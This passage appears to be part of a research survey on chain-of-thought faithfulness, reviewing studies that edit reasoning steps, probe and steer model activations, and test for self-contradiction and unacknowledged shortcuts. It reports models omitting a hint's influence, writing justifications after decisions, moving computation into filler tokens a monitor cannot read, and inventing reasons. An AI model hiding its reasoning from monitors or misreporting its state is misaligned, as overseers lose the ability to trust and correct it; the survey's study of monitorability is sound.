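Three studies from September and October 2026 tried to establish when written steps matter. All three used small models and mostly studied ordinary chains of thought rather than long reasoning traces.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied task difficulty. They took questions from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. They counted the error as propagated if the final answer was now wrong. The table shows how often errors propagated, with each model's normal accuracy in parentheses.

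| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more on tasks that were harder for the model. The comparison between datasets is imperfect, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in GSM8K and used misleading sentences elsewhere. But changing numbers in a harder arithmetic task raised Gemma's rate from 3.9% to 64.5%. Within MMLU, where the format and types of edit were the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

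Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit. This understates how much the type of edit can matter in a given task. On the harder arithmetic task, misleading sentences produced errors only 18.6% of the time, far less often than altered numbers did. The automatic scoring also overstated the propagation rate on BIG-Bench Hard. In a small random sample, human annotators found propagation in 24% of cases there, compared with 44% under the original labels, though the human figures for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%) were still lower.

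The results for the R1 distillation provide little evidence about reasoning traces, because Jia and Mu edited the numbered steps that the model wrote after the closing think tag, when its whole trace was already in place. They also chose the most probable token every time instead of sampling at the recommended setting, which may be why the model solved only 38.5% of the GSM8K problems, compared with about 85% in public benchmarks.

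In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested whether model size and post-training affect reliance on the chain of thought, using a task in which every correct step is known. Four boxes contain the letters A to D, and the model tracks them through 2 to 24 swaps. Suppose the first swap gives B, A, C, D, and Xin changes this line to D, A, C, B. If the next swap exchanges boxes 2 and 3, a model that uses the written line will continue with D, C, A, B, while one that ignores it will write B, C, A, D.

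Xin tested 25 checkpoints from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. The smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) followed the edit 16% to 18% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter ones 97% to 100%. Small models often lose track of the boxes even without an edit, so Xin also ran the comparison on only the problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. Among models that could do the task reasonably well, the larger ones still followed the edit more often. Across all 25 checkpoints, the rate of following the edit correlated almost perfectly with the ability to track the boxes (r = 0.99).

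Post-training made little difference. The original and post-trained Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters differed by no more than about 3 percentage points on problems with correct earlier steps. However, Xin ran the post-trained models with thinking mode off, so the comparison doesn't show whether a long reasoning trace would change the result.

Larger models followed false steps more often here, although von Recum and colleagues found that larger models recovered better from edits. Xin attributes a similar conflict with another study to the kind of error. A wrong calculation usually contradicts something in the question, which a capable model can check. To detect a wrong but valid arrangement of boxes, the model would have to redo every earlier swap.

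The third study, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), is about whether a reader can tell which steps matter. The researchers measured a step's importance as the change in the probability that the model reaches its original final answer. They estimated this by resampling 50 times at every step of 1,800 responses per model, from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly with thinking switched off. They counted a step as consequential if they were confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

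Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential, and even fewer with thinking switched on. Responses to AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to easier problems were less likely to. The text was a poor guide to which steps were consequential. In one trace, the model twice suspected an error. Checking the setup of the problem the first time had no effect, but questioning the position of one point the second time raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

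Judge models mostly failed to identify the important steps. The best one without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Du and colleagues then trained models for the task. In responses with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps that the better of these models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the achievable maximum. In responses with correct answers, only 8% to 16% were, against a maximum of about 72%.

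A step can be unimportant by this measure and still be necessary. If a model always works out part of a logical expression correctly, resampling from before that step will produce it again, so its importance is zero even though the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues found that with thinking switched on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But they estimated each response's chance of ending correctly by letting the model write out the rest of its reasoning, so the result may likewise show only that the reasoning reliably succeeds.

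Du and colleagues also tested a planted cue suggesting that the writer wasn't in the wrong, using 100 descriptions of personal conflicts and the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking on. The share of responses containing a consequential step was 58% without the cue and 15% with it. The apparent conflict with the gradual climb in *Thought Branches* may arise because Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt when they resampled, so the model could move toward the suggested answer from any point, whatever it had written so far. Their cue was also very strong, since the model agreed with it 95% of the time. The text of such a trace could still carry a bias into a prompt without the cue, as it did for Macar and colleagues.

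### Tasks that the model cannot do without writing

These results fit an argument that Xin credits to Emmons and colleagues (2025). A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next token. If a task needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the answer depends on the text and a monitor can see the work. If the model can do the task without writing, the trace may be accurate and still play no part in the answer.

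In the box task, every capable model that Xin tested was at chance without written steps once a problem had four or more swaps. These were mostly the same models that followed edited steps faithfully. METR's experiment with complex clues supports the same argument on a less artificial task.

The argument doesn't extend to influences that need no written work, such as a professor's opinion, so a trace can omit these even if it is full of necessary steps. A monitor must also be able to read the necessary text. Xin cites research by Pfau and colleagues in which models moved some of their computation into filler tokens, which would be useless to a monitor.

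Jia and Mu point out that a model that depends on its trace will often follow a wrong step to the end, so a monitor has to catch the error before the model acts on it.

Which tasks are hard depends on the model. On problems with two swaps, the post-trained Qwen3 models' accuracy without written steps rose from 9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 58% at 14 billion. Xin therefore recommends tracking how well models answer without a chain of thought. Activation probes can also test whether a model has reached its answer before it writes the steps. If a new model can do four or eight swaps without writing them down, its trace on those problems will be weaker evidence of how it got the answer, even if it reads the same as an earlier model's trace.

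## Measurements of the model's internal activations

Researchers who have a model's weights can read its activations as it writes and check whether they contain information about the answer before it appears in the text. Unlike forcing the model to answer, this does not interrupt its reasoning trace.

### What a probe can and can't establish

The activations for each token are a long list of numbers, which every layer changes. They depend on the token and the tokens before it, so the activations halfway through a trace can carry information about the question, a hint and the reasoning so far. Hosting services return text but not activations, so researchers need the model's weights to compute them.

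No single activation represents "Jupiter", so researchers train a probe to find patterns across many activations. They run the model on thousands of multiple-choice questions, save the activations partway through each reasoning trace and label them with the letter the model chose. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns how much weight to give each activation when scoring each letter. If it predicts the model's choice on new questions much more often than the 25% expected from guessing, the activations contained information about the answer the model would give.

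The model may never use the information that a probe finds in its activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a main limitation of probing. On the planet question, a probe might recover the rotation period of Mars from the activations even if that figure has no effect on the model's choice of Jupiter. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the features a probe relied on most had little overlap with those that affected the model's output. Removing features that only the probe used changed the output much less than removing features that both the probe and the model used. Because of this limitation, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the activations.

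### Three ways to predict R1's answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out how early a model's final answer becomes readable. They tested R1-0528, gpt-oss-120b and the four R1 distillations on Qwen. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. They obtained the large models' traces from hosted copies and computed the activations for that text separately. At each point in a trace, they predicted the final letter in three ways:

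- Attention probe. A small classifier reads the activations of all tokens up to that point.
- Forced answer. The researchers close the trace, start the answer for the model and record the probabilities of A, B, C and D.
- Monitor. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the unfinished trace and names the answer the model is heading for, or replies "N/A" if the text doesn't yet favor one.

An attention probe learns which tokens to read as well as what to look for. In its simplest form, it computes

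$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{s \le T} \exp(q \cdot h_s)}, \qquad P(\text{answer}) = \text{softmax}\Big(W \sum_{t \le T} \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, and $T$ is the point the trace has reached. The probe learns $q$, which determines how much each token counts, and $W$, which turns the weighted average into a score for each letter. It predicted the final letter with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU traces. A linear probe that read one token at a time was only 32% accurate, which suggests that information about the answer is found at particular tokens rather than at every one.

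Boppana and colleagues also trained a probe on random labels. It scored 28%, about chance, and they conclude that their real probe reads out information already in the activations instead of working out the answer itself. This control only weakly supports their conclusion, because random labels contain nothing that could help on new questions. Even a probe capable of solving the questions would have scored near chance.

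On MMLU, R1's probe and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% as soon as the prompt ended. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods increased gradually over the trace.

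The study summarizes these curves by measuring how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise in each twentieth of the trace, then averaging the differences between the two rates. If the monitor's accuracy climbed steadily from 20% to 90% over the trace while the probe's stayed at 90%, the result would be about 0.7, taking the whole trace as the unit of length. A value near zero means that the two accuracies rise at similar rates.

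| Model | Questions | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answer vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on MMLU largely performative and the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond more genuine. MMLU mostly tests recall, so a model can often answer without working anything out. The contrast is much weaker for gpt-oss, whose GPQA value is more than half its MMLU value. The researchers trained their probes on MMLU, and the gpt-oss probe transferred poorly to the harder questions. However, forced answers, which need no training, show the same pattern.

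The measure also compares rates of improvement, so two curves that rose in parallel would score zero however far apart they were. R1's score of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore doesn't show that its answers were unreadable at the start. At the beginning of those traces, at least one of the probe and the forced answer already matched the final answer in about 60% of cases, compared with 44% for two independent random guesses.

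Part of the early gap on MMLU comes from the monitor's prompt, which included instructions not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The opening of a trace also often only restates the problem. The instructions are reasonable for measuring the information in the text, but a monitor allowed to guess would have produced a smaller gap.

### Model size, backtracking and stopping early

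Probes could read the answer earlier in larger models. Averaged over the whole trace, probe accuracy on MMLU was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation, 64% for the 7-billion one, 72% and 73% for the next two sizes, and 88% for R1. Larger models store more facts, so fewer questions require reasoning. This agrees with Xin's finding that larger models can track more swaps without writing them down.

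The trend depends mostly on the smallest and largest models, since the best probes for the three middle models gave similar results and many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed to learn. R1 also differs from its distillations in training as well as size, because it went through reinforcement learning and they were only trained to imitate text.

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether backtracking is performative. They had Gemini mark every step that contained a self-correction, a reconsideration or a sudden realization. They called a trace highly confident if the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout, as it did in 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces. Gemini marked 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. For gpt-oss, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

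Turning points are therefore about twice as common when the probe's confidence is lower, which is evidence that they often accompany real uncertainty. This difference is too small to support the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as likely in the ten steps after a large probe shift, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results varied with the size of the window.

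Some traces fit the idea well. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe initially predicted option B, which follows Python 2 syntax, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

A probe that is usually right about the final answer can also save tokens by stopping the trace early. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. The body of the paper gives different figures for R1, with savings of 68% on MMLU when stopping at 95% confidence and 50% on GPQA-Diamond when stopping at 80%. R1 retained 97% of its original performance in both cases. The savings depend on the confidence threshold and on how much accuracy loss is acceptable.

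### Readable is not the same as decided

When a probe gives B a probability of 90%, it predicts the letter the model will finally choose. The model's preference for B at that moment could be weaker than 90% if early favorites usually become final answers. Forcing the model to answer immediately partly addresses this, because the model itself picks the letter, but it may pick a favorite without having settled on it.

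A probe may also be detecting the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained the same kind of probe to predict either the option the model was about to mention or its final answer. They tested the probes on Qwen3.5-4B's activations during an artificial reasoning task, just before the model named a wrong option. The probes identified the upcoming option 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. A probe that scores well just before the model writes its answer could therefore be detecting the upcoming word rather than a decision.

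This probably doesn't explain the early results on R1. Han and colleagues used an attention probe over the whole trace of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, and it predicted the final answer much better than the next option. Its accuracy on the final answer was already 40 percentage points above the baseline before the trace had mentioned any option. They also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a weaker probe that covered only 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the trace, it scored 29%, compared with 27% for always guessing the most common letter, but the probe's weakness may explain the low score.

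### Is continuing unfaithful or only redundant?

Reasoning models write a lot after their answers have stopped changing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 to answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces. They used only problems on which the trace substantially raised the model's confidence. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. On average, the boundary was closer to the middle of the trace than to the end. Its position depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss after 43% to 68%.

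They then altered numbers in gpt-oss's traces on AIME 2025. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. With half the numbers changed, the rates were 27% and 72%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first condition also cut off the rest of the trace, where the model might have detected the changes. The text after the boundary still had some effect, since changing half its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

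Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. But a second calculation that confirms the first also leaves the answer unchanged, even though it might have caught a mistake. Testing whether checking has an effect therefore requires including traces in which the model first went wrong. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined traces that proposed more than one answer. Pushing the activations toward higher confidence suppressed backtracking and made models slightly less likely to recover from a wrong proposal. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so most but not all of the checking was unnecessary.

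A larger comparison, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), includes R1's distillations and the ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Li, Yang and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers, and compared it with whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged over nine models and seven benchmarks. In 58% of the recorded mismatches, the internal probability was hardly changing, and the researchers interpret these steps as text written after the answer had settled. Replacing such steps left accuracy essentially the same.

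That interpretation may not fit every case. As the main text defines the category, it could also include steps where the probability stays near zero because the trace has mentioned the right answer only while listing options. The comparison with Qwen2.5 showed mixed results for distillation. At 32 billion parameters, steps in this category made up 57.6% of mismatches in the ordinary model and 37.4% in the R1 distillation, but open disagreement between the text and the internal signal rose from 7.1% to 28.9%.

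Text written after a model has settled on an answer can be faithful or unfaithful, depending on what it claims. For example, a model that has settled on Jupiter might then write that Saturn takes 10.7 hours to rotate. This is true but unnecessary, and it doesn't mislead readers about why the model chose Jupiter. If the model instead writes "I'm still torn between Jupiter and Saturn", the sentence misreports its state and is likely to mislead readers. Under the stricter definition, which requires a step to help cause the output, both sentences are unfaithful.

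Most of the text in these studies seems closer to the first kind. Boppana and colleagues make a similar point using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation: the traces are usually relevant and not blatantly false, but they are too long and omit the fact that the answer is already clear. The expressions of doubt are a more serious problem, though R1 wrote fewer of them when its answer was readable throughout. The main problem for a monitor is timing, because the text may look like a decision being formed when the decision came earlier.

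### Two case studies on one R1 distillation

Li and colleagues, who proposed the four tiers of access, examined the internal activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in both of their experiments. In the code-security experiment, they trained linear probes to detect whether an analysis identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data, or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The probes had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.98. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

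Classifiers given only the words of the analyses did about as well as the probes. The researchers had recorded the activations while the model reread its own text, so a probe could succeed by detecting words already in the text. The probes' performance relative to the text classifiers was no better on the model's own analyses than on those written by the 70-billion-parameter distillation. In 170 of the 200 cases, the text was taken from after the closing think tag, so these results concern the model's explanations more than its reasoning traces.

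To test causation, Li and colleagues then held the model's activations at their average value along the direction the probe used to detect an identified vulnerability, both while the model read and while it wrote. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same with each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. Intervening on the probe's direction also stopped the model from identifying a vulnerability in 13 of the 27 responses where it had previously done so.

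This is some evidence that the direction affects the answer, but the margin over the most disruptive random direction is small. The researchers could compare verdicts in only 36 of the 59 pairs, because their program couldn't read a verdict from the other outputs. The p-values for the two effects were 0.051 and 0.034, without correction for multiple tests.

They repeated the monitor test, but not the probe tests, on QwQ-32B and the 70-billion-parameter distillation, which is based on Llama. The jury of OpenAI models again did worse than always answering "correct" would have, scoring 56% against 65% for QwQ and 55% against 62% for the larger distillation. It rated all ten of QwQ's incorrect analyses "partially correct". A second human expert, who judged the 14-billion-parameter model's analyses from the same material, agreed moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.56), so the task was hard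 but feasible. The jury's kappa with either expert was about 0.15.

In the other experiment, an expert's endorsement had turned right answers into wrong ones on 48 questions, and Li and colleagues looked for the place in the network where this happened. They used activation patching, copying activations from a run without the endorsement into a run with it, and calculated how much of the original preference came back:

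$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

Here the margin $m$ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the hinted one. If the margin is 4 without the endorsement, −2 with it and 1 after patching, then $R$ is 0.5, meaning the patch restored half of the difference. Patching a site that carries the endorsement's influence should restore more of the difference in cases where the answer switched than in control cases where it didn't.

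None of seven analyses reliably identified such a site. One scan across six layers and the last 24 token positions found a promising difference, but it disappeared when the researchers patched the selected sites together and when they tested the sites on cases not used to select them. The researchers do not conclude that no mechanism exists. The comparisons are hard to interpret because the scores were limited to between 0 and 1 and the denominator differed between switched and control cases. A spread-out mechanism would also fit the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues describe, in which a hint slightly biases many sentences. If the mechanism is spread out in this way, no single patch near the answer would undo the hint's effect.

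Detecting a hint's influence may be easier than locating it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-8B and two ordinary models, using only traces that didn't mention the hint. At the end of the trace, the probes were better than GPT-5-nano, which read the whole trace, at distinguishing answers the hint had changed from answers the model would have given anyway. A probe applied before the model had written anything predicted these changes about as well as GPT-5-nano detected them from the full trace.

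The probe may be detecting uncertainty about the question rather than that the model had already accepted the hint, since models switch answers more easily when their confidence is low. GPT-5-nano is also a small model, and a stronger monitor might have matched the probe. Even so, a probe that works when the trace doesn't mention the hint would be useful to an overseer with access to the activations.

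### Steering the reasoning

Steering vectors provide causal evidence, which probes alone do not. Venhoff and colleagues used one to make R1 distillations backtrack more or less often, and also computed vectors for expressing uncertainty and testing examples. They had GPT-4o mark where each behavior occurred in traces for 500 tasks, then averaged the activations over those passages and the token just before each one, to capture the point where the behavior begins. They chose layers by estimating how strongly adding the vector at each one would change the next-token probabilities. The best layers for backtracking were 12 in the 8-billion Llama model, 17 in the smallest Qwen model and 29 in the 14-billion one. On 50 new tasks, the vectors for uncertainty and example testing likewise made those behaviors more or less frequent.

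Backtracking therefore has an internal cause that researchers can manipulate. This is evidence that "wait" is connected to something else in the network and isn't only a verbal habit, but it doesn't show that a particular "wait" reflects real doubt or improves the answer.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, examined this cause in the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation. The vectors most effective at inducing backtracking came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before it, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Adding a vector computed from the original Llama model, which had never learned to reason in R1's style, also made the distillation backtrack, but it didn't have this effect on the original model. The vector didn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something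 more abstract that the distillation learned to respond to.

The same vector was a poor probe for backtracking. It was active in much of the text, including places with no backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. Ward and colleagues conclude that it is one component of a larger mechanism. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, but the increase was much smaller than with the vector.

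Steering a model's activations can change its decisions as well as its style. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could often predict, before a reasoning model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Pushing the activations along the corresponding direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning that followed often contained justifications for the new decision rather than objections to it.

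## Checks on traces without planted hints

Few real questions contain a planted hint, so a model that conceals its use of such hints in tests may rarely do so in ordinary use. Hint tests also cover only the influences that someone thought to plant, so they could miss habits that nobody suspected. Researchers therefore also look for signs of unfaithfulness in answers to ordinary questions.

### Questions asked in both directions

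Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models to compare two things, such as the areas of two cities, and asked the reverse question separately. Answering Yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" is a contradiction. If both traces give plausible arguments and the model tends to answer Yes to questions of that form, the tendency probably influenced its answers, though it appears in neither trace.

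Each model answered every question ten times. A pair of questions counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of the same form, the model leaned toward Yes or No by at least 5 points, although each was correct half the time.
3. The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against this lean.

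One of DeepSeek-R1's question pairs was about Carson City, Nevada, and Cape May County, New Jersey. R1 wrongly answered No in six of ten attempts when asked whether Carson City is north of the county, but correctly answered No all ten times when the places were swapped. To justify the wrong answers, R1 compared Carson City (39.16°N) with the county's northernmost point (39.3°N). For the reversed question, it used the county's main latitude, 38.93°N.

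This pair is ambiguous because the county extends both north and south of Carson City's latitude. If "north of" means north of every part, No is the correct answer to both questions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, gave a cleaner example when it compared two Indian films. In one set of 25 attempts, it always answered that *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*. In another set of 25, it gave the opposite answer 23 times. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but dated *Puratchikkaaran* to 1990 in one trace and 2013 in another. With thinking off, it replied that it had no specific information about the release of *Puratchikkaaran*. It expressed uncertainty about the dates in about a third of its thinking traces, but in none of its final responses.

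### How often models contradicted themselves

The table gives the share of 4,834 pairs that met all three conditions.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% | 0.00–0.10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0.06–0.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% | 0.12–0.39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 0.22–0.55% |
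| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23% | 0.92–1.55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | 1.47–2.23% |
| Qwen 32B (probably QwQ-32B) | 4.50% | 3.92–5.09% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.57–14.47% |

The paper labels the model "Qwen 32B" in its main results but "QwQ-32B" in a check with a second judge. If these are the same model, QwQ contradicted itself about twelve times as often as R1, so training a model to reason doesn't guarantee a low rate of contradiction. GPT-4o matched R1's rate without such training.

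These are the revised figures from 2026. In the first version of the study, R1's rate was 5.3% across 7,400 pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues then rebuilt the dataset, using five rounds of manual inspection to improve a filter for ambiguous questions. Such questions probably caused most of R1's apparent unfaithfulness in the first version.

Ambiguity could still explain the rest. A human annotator judged 2% of a sample from the final dataset ambiguous, which would be about 97 pairs across the whole dataset, while R1's 0.37% is 18 pairs. The same goes for the other models with very low rates, but not for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers drew 100 responses per question, 13 of R1's 18 pairs still met the conditions, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. However, an ambiguous question could also produce a stable pattern.

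The wording of a question may also change which facts a model recalls. If those facts then determine the answer, each trace accurately describes the model's reasoning, and the model is merely inconsistent. But Arcuschin and colleagues point to pairs in which a model kept its facts and changed only its argument. These made up a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs across eight models. Their classifier found changed facts in every R1 pair it examined, so R1 provides no such cases. They also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B that predicted its lean toward Yes or No before it had written any reasoning. This suggests that Llama's lean precedes its reasoning, but doesn't show that the lean causes the answers or that R1 works the same way.

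Claude did slightly worse with a larger thinking budget. With 1,024 tokens, it gave no definite answer in at least one of ten attempts on 27.1% of questions, compared with 6.5% with 64,000 tokens. In some of these cases, Claude invented reasons for a Yes or No in the longer traces where it had declined to answer in the shorter ones.

### Shortcuts in hard mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also searched for illogical steps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only solutions that reached the right answer. A step counted as an unfaithful shortcut if it was plainly invalid, helped the model reach its answer, and was never acknowledged as a mistake. A Claude model screened every step with eight yes-or-no questions, and a researcher reviewed the solutions it flagged.

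One problem is to find the positive integers $n$ for which the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking, tried one set of values for $n = 2$, which did not satisfy the equation. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every $n \geq 2$. The response contains no such examination, although its answer, $n = 1$, is correct.

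The researchers confirmed shortcuts in 2 of R1's 172 correct solutions and in one of QwQ-32B-Preview's. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they confirmed shortcuts in 5 of 114 with thinking and 13 of 69 without. They treat these rates as lower bounds. A newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 17 of R1's solutions before any manual review.

In separate conversations, R1 judged a step in each of its two solutions with confirmed shortcuts to be clearly illogical. Arcuschin and colleagues read this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But R1 also flagged 34 solutions where the researchers had confirmed no shortcut, so it may just grade harshly. Recognizing an error on rereading also doesn't show that the model noticed it while writing.

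### Low rates here and high omission rates in hint tests

R1's 0.37% seems hard to reconcile with the hint tests. Chua and Evans found that R1 failed to acknowledge a professor's influence in 41% of switched answers, and Cornish and Rogers found that it mentioned a strong helpful hint less than 2% of the time.

The gap arises mainly because the percentages have different denominators. Chua and Evans's rate covers only switched answers, while the reversed-question test counts every pair, including the great majority in which no bias decided the answer. Suppose a lean toward No decides the answer in 4 of 1,000 pairs and no trace mentions it. The reversed-question rate is 0.4%, but the omission rate among affected answers is 100%. A low rate therefore shows that this kind of bias rarely decides R1's answers, not that R1 would disclose the bias when it does.

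The test also misses many influences. A bias that changes three answers in ten falls short of the 50-point threshold. A bias toward one of the items being compared, rather than toward the word Yes or No, produces no contradiction. For example, a model that wrongly favored Saturn whenever it compared the lengths of planets' days would answer both questions about Saturn and Jupiter consistently and pass.

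The 0.37% rate is also not an estimate for everyday use, because the researchers deliberately made their naturally worded questions hard by choosing obscure people, places and works. The rate may be even lower on familiar subjects, since bias has less influence on the answer when a model has learned the relevant facts. Contradictions would be harder to detect on questions of judgment, where several answers are defensible.

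### When R1's answer departs from its trace

Researchers can also compare a trace with the answer that follows it. Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 to draw objects, such as a dog and a house, using text characters. R1 rarely refined a draft and tended to start over. Its final drawing often differed from the last draft in the trace, even when the trace had labeled that draft as final. The drafts may still have affected the final drawing, since they were all in R1's context.

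On mathematics problems, R1 sometimes found the right solution, wrongly rejected it while checking, and gave a different answer. Marjanović and colleagues suggest this is one reason its longest traces tend to be less accurate. In these cases the answer follows from the end of the trace but not from the correct work earlier, so a reader who stops at the first solution will misjudge what R1 answered and why.

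An answer can also contradict a model's stated beliefs while the trace explains the contradiction. In another experiment, the researchers attached false passages to 100 factual questions, and R1 gave the passage's false answer 78% of the time. One passage claimed that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. R1 wrote that Oslo is far south of the circle and that the passage might be wrong. It then decided to follow the passage because the question was based on it, and answered "Oslo". The trace attributes the answer to the passage, as hint tests require. This may be easier for R1 to write than that it deferred to a professor, because answering from a supplied text is a normal task.

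On open-ended questions about cultural values, R1 generally wrote traces of 500 to 700 tokens in English but often wrote none in Chinese.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

Most traces are in ordinary language, which a program can't reliably check. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, instead used synthetic grade-school mathematics in which every quantity and dependency is known. They trained tiny models only on these problems, with 124 million parameters and an architecture like that of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model). The results show what can happen under clean conditions but don't measure how often it happens in R1.

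In one of their problems, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts:

- Manatees in the marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
- Salivary glands per manatee: 21
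- Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
- Organs in the marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

Suppose that in the third step a model adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea. Both numbers are 21, so the answer is still 14, but the trace is invalid because it uses the wrong quantity.

The researchers trained their main model only on valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations, and then tested it on longer ones.

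| Operations | Correct answers (of 4,096) | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces contained no errors of form or arithmetic. The program could identify them as invalid only by comparing them with the problem, so a monitor that checked only for internal consistency would have missed them.

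An invalid trace doesn't derive its answer from the problem, but it can still be faithful. If the model in the manatee example added the wrong quantity, its trace faithfully records a mistake that happened to produce the right answer. Puduppully and colleagues therefore say their experiments don't measure faithfulness.

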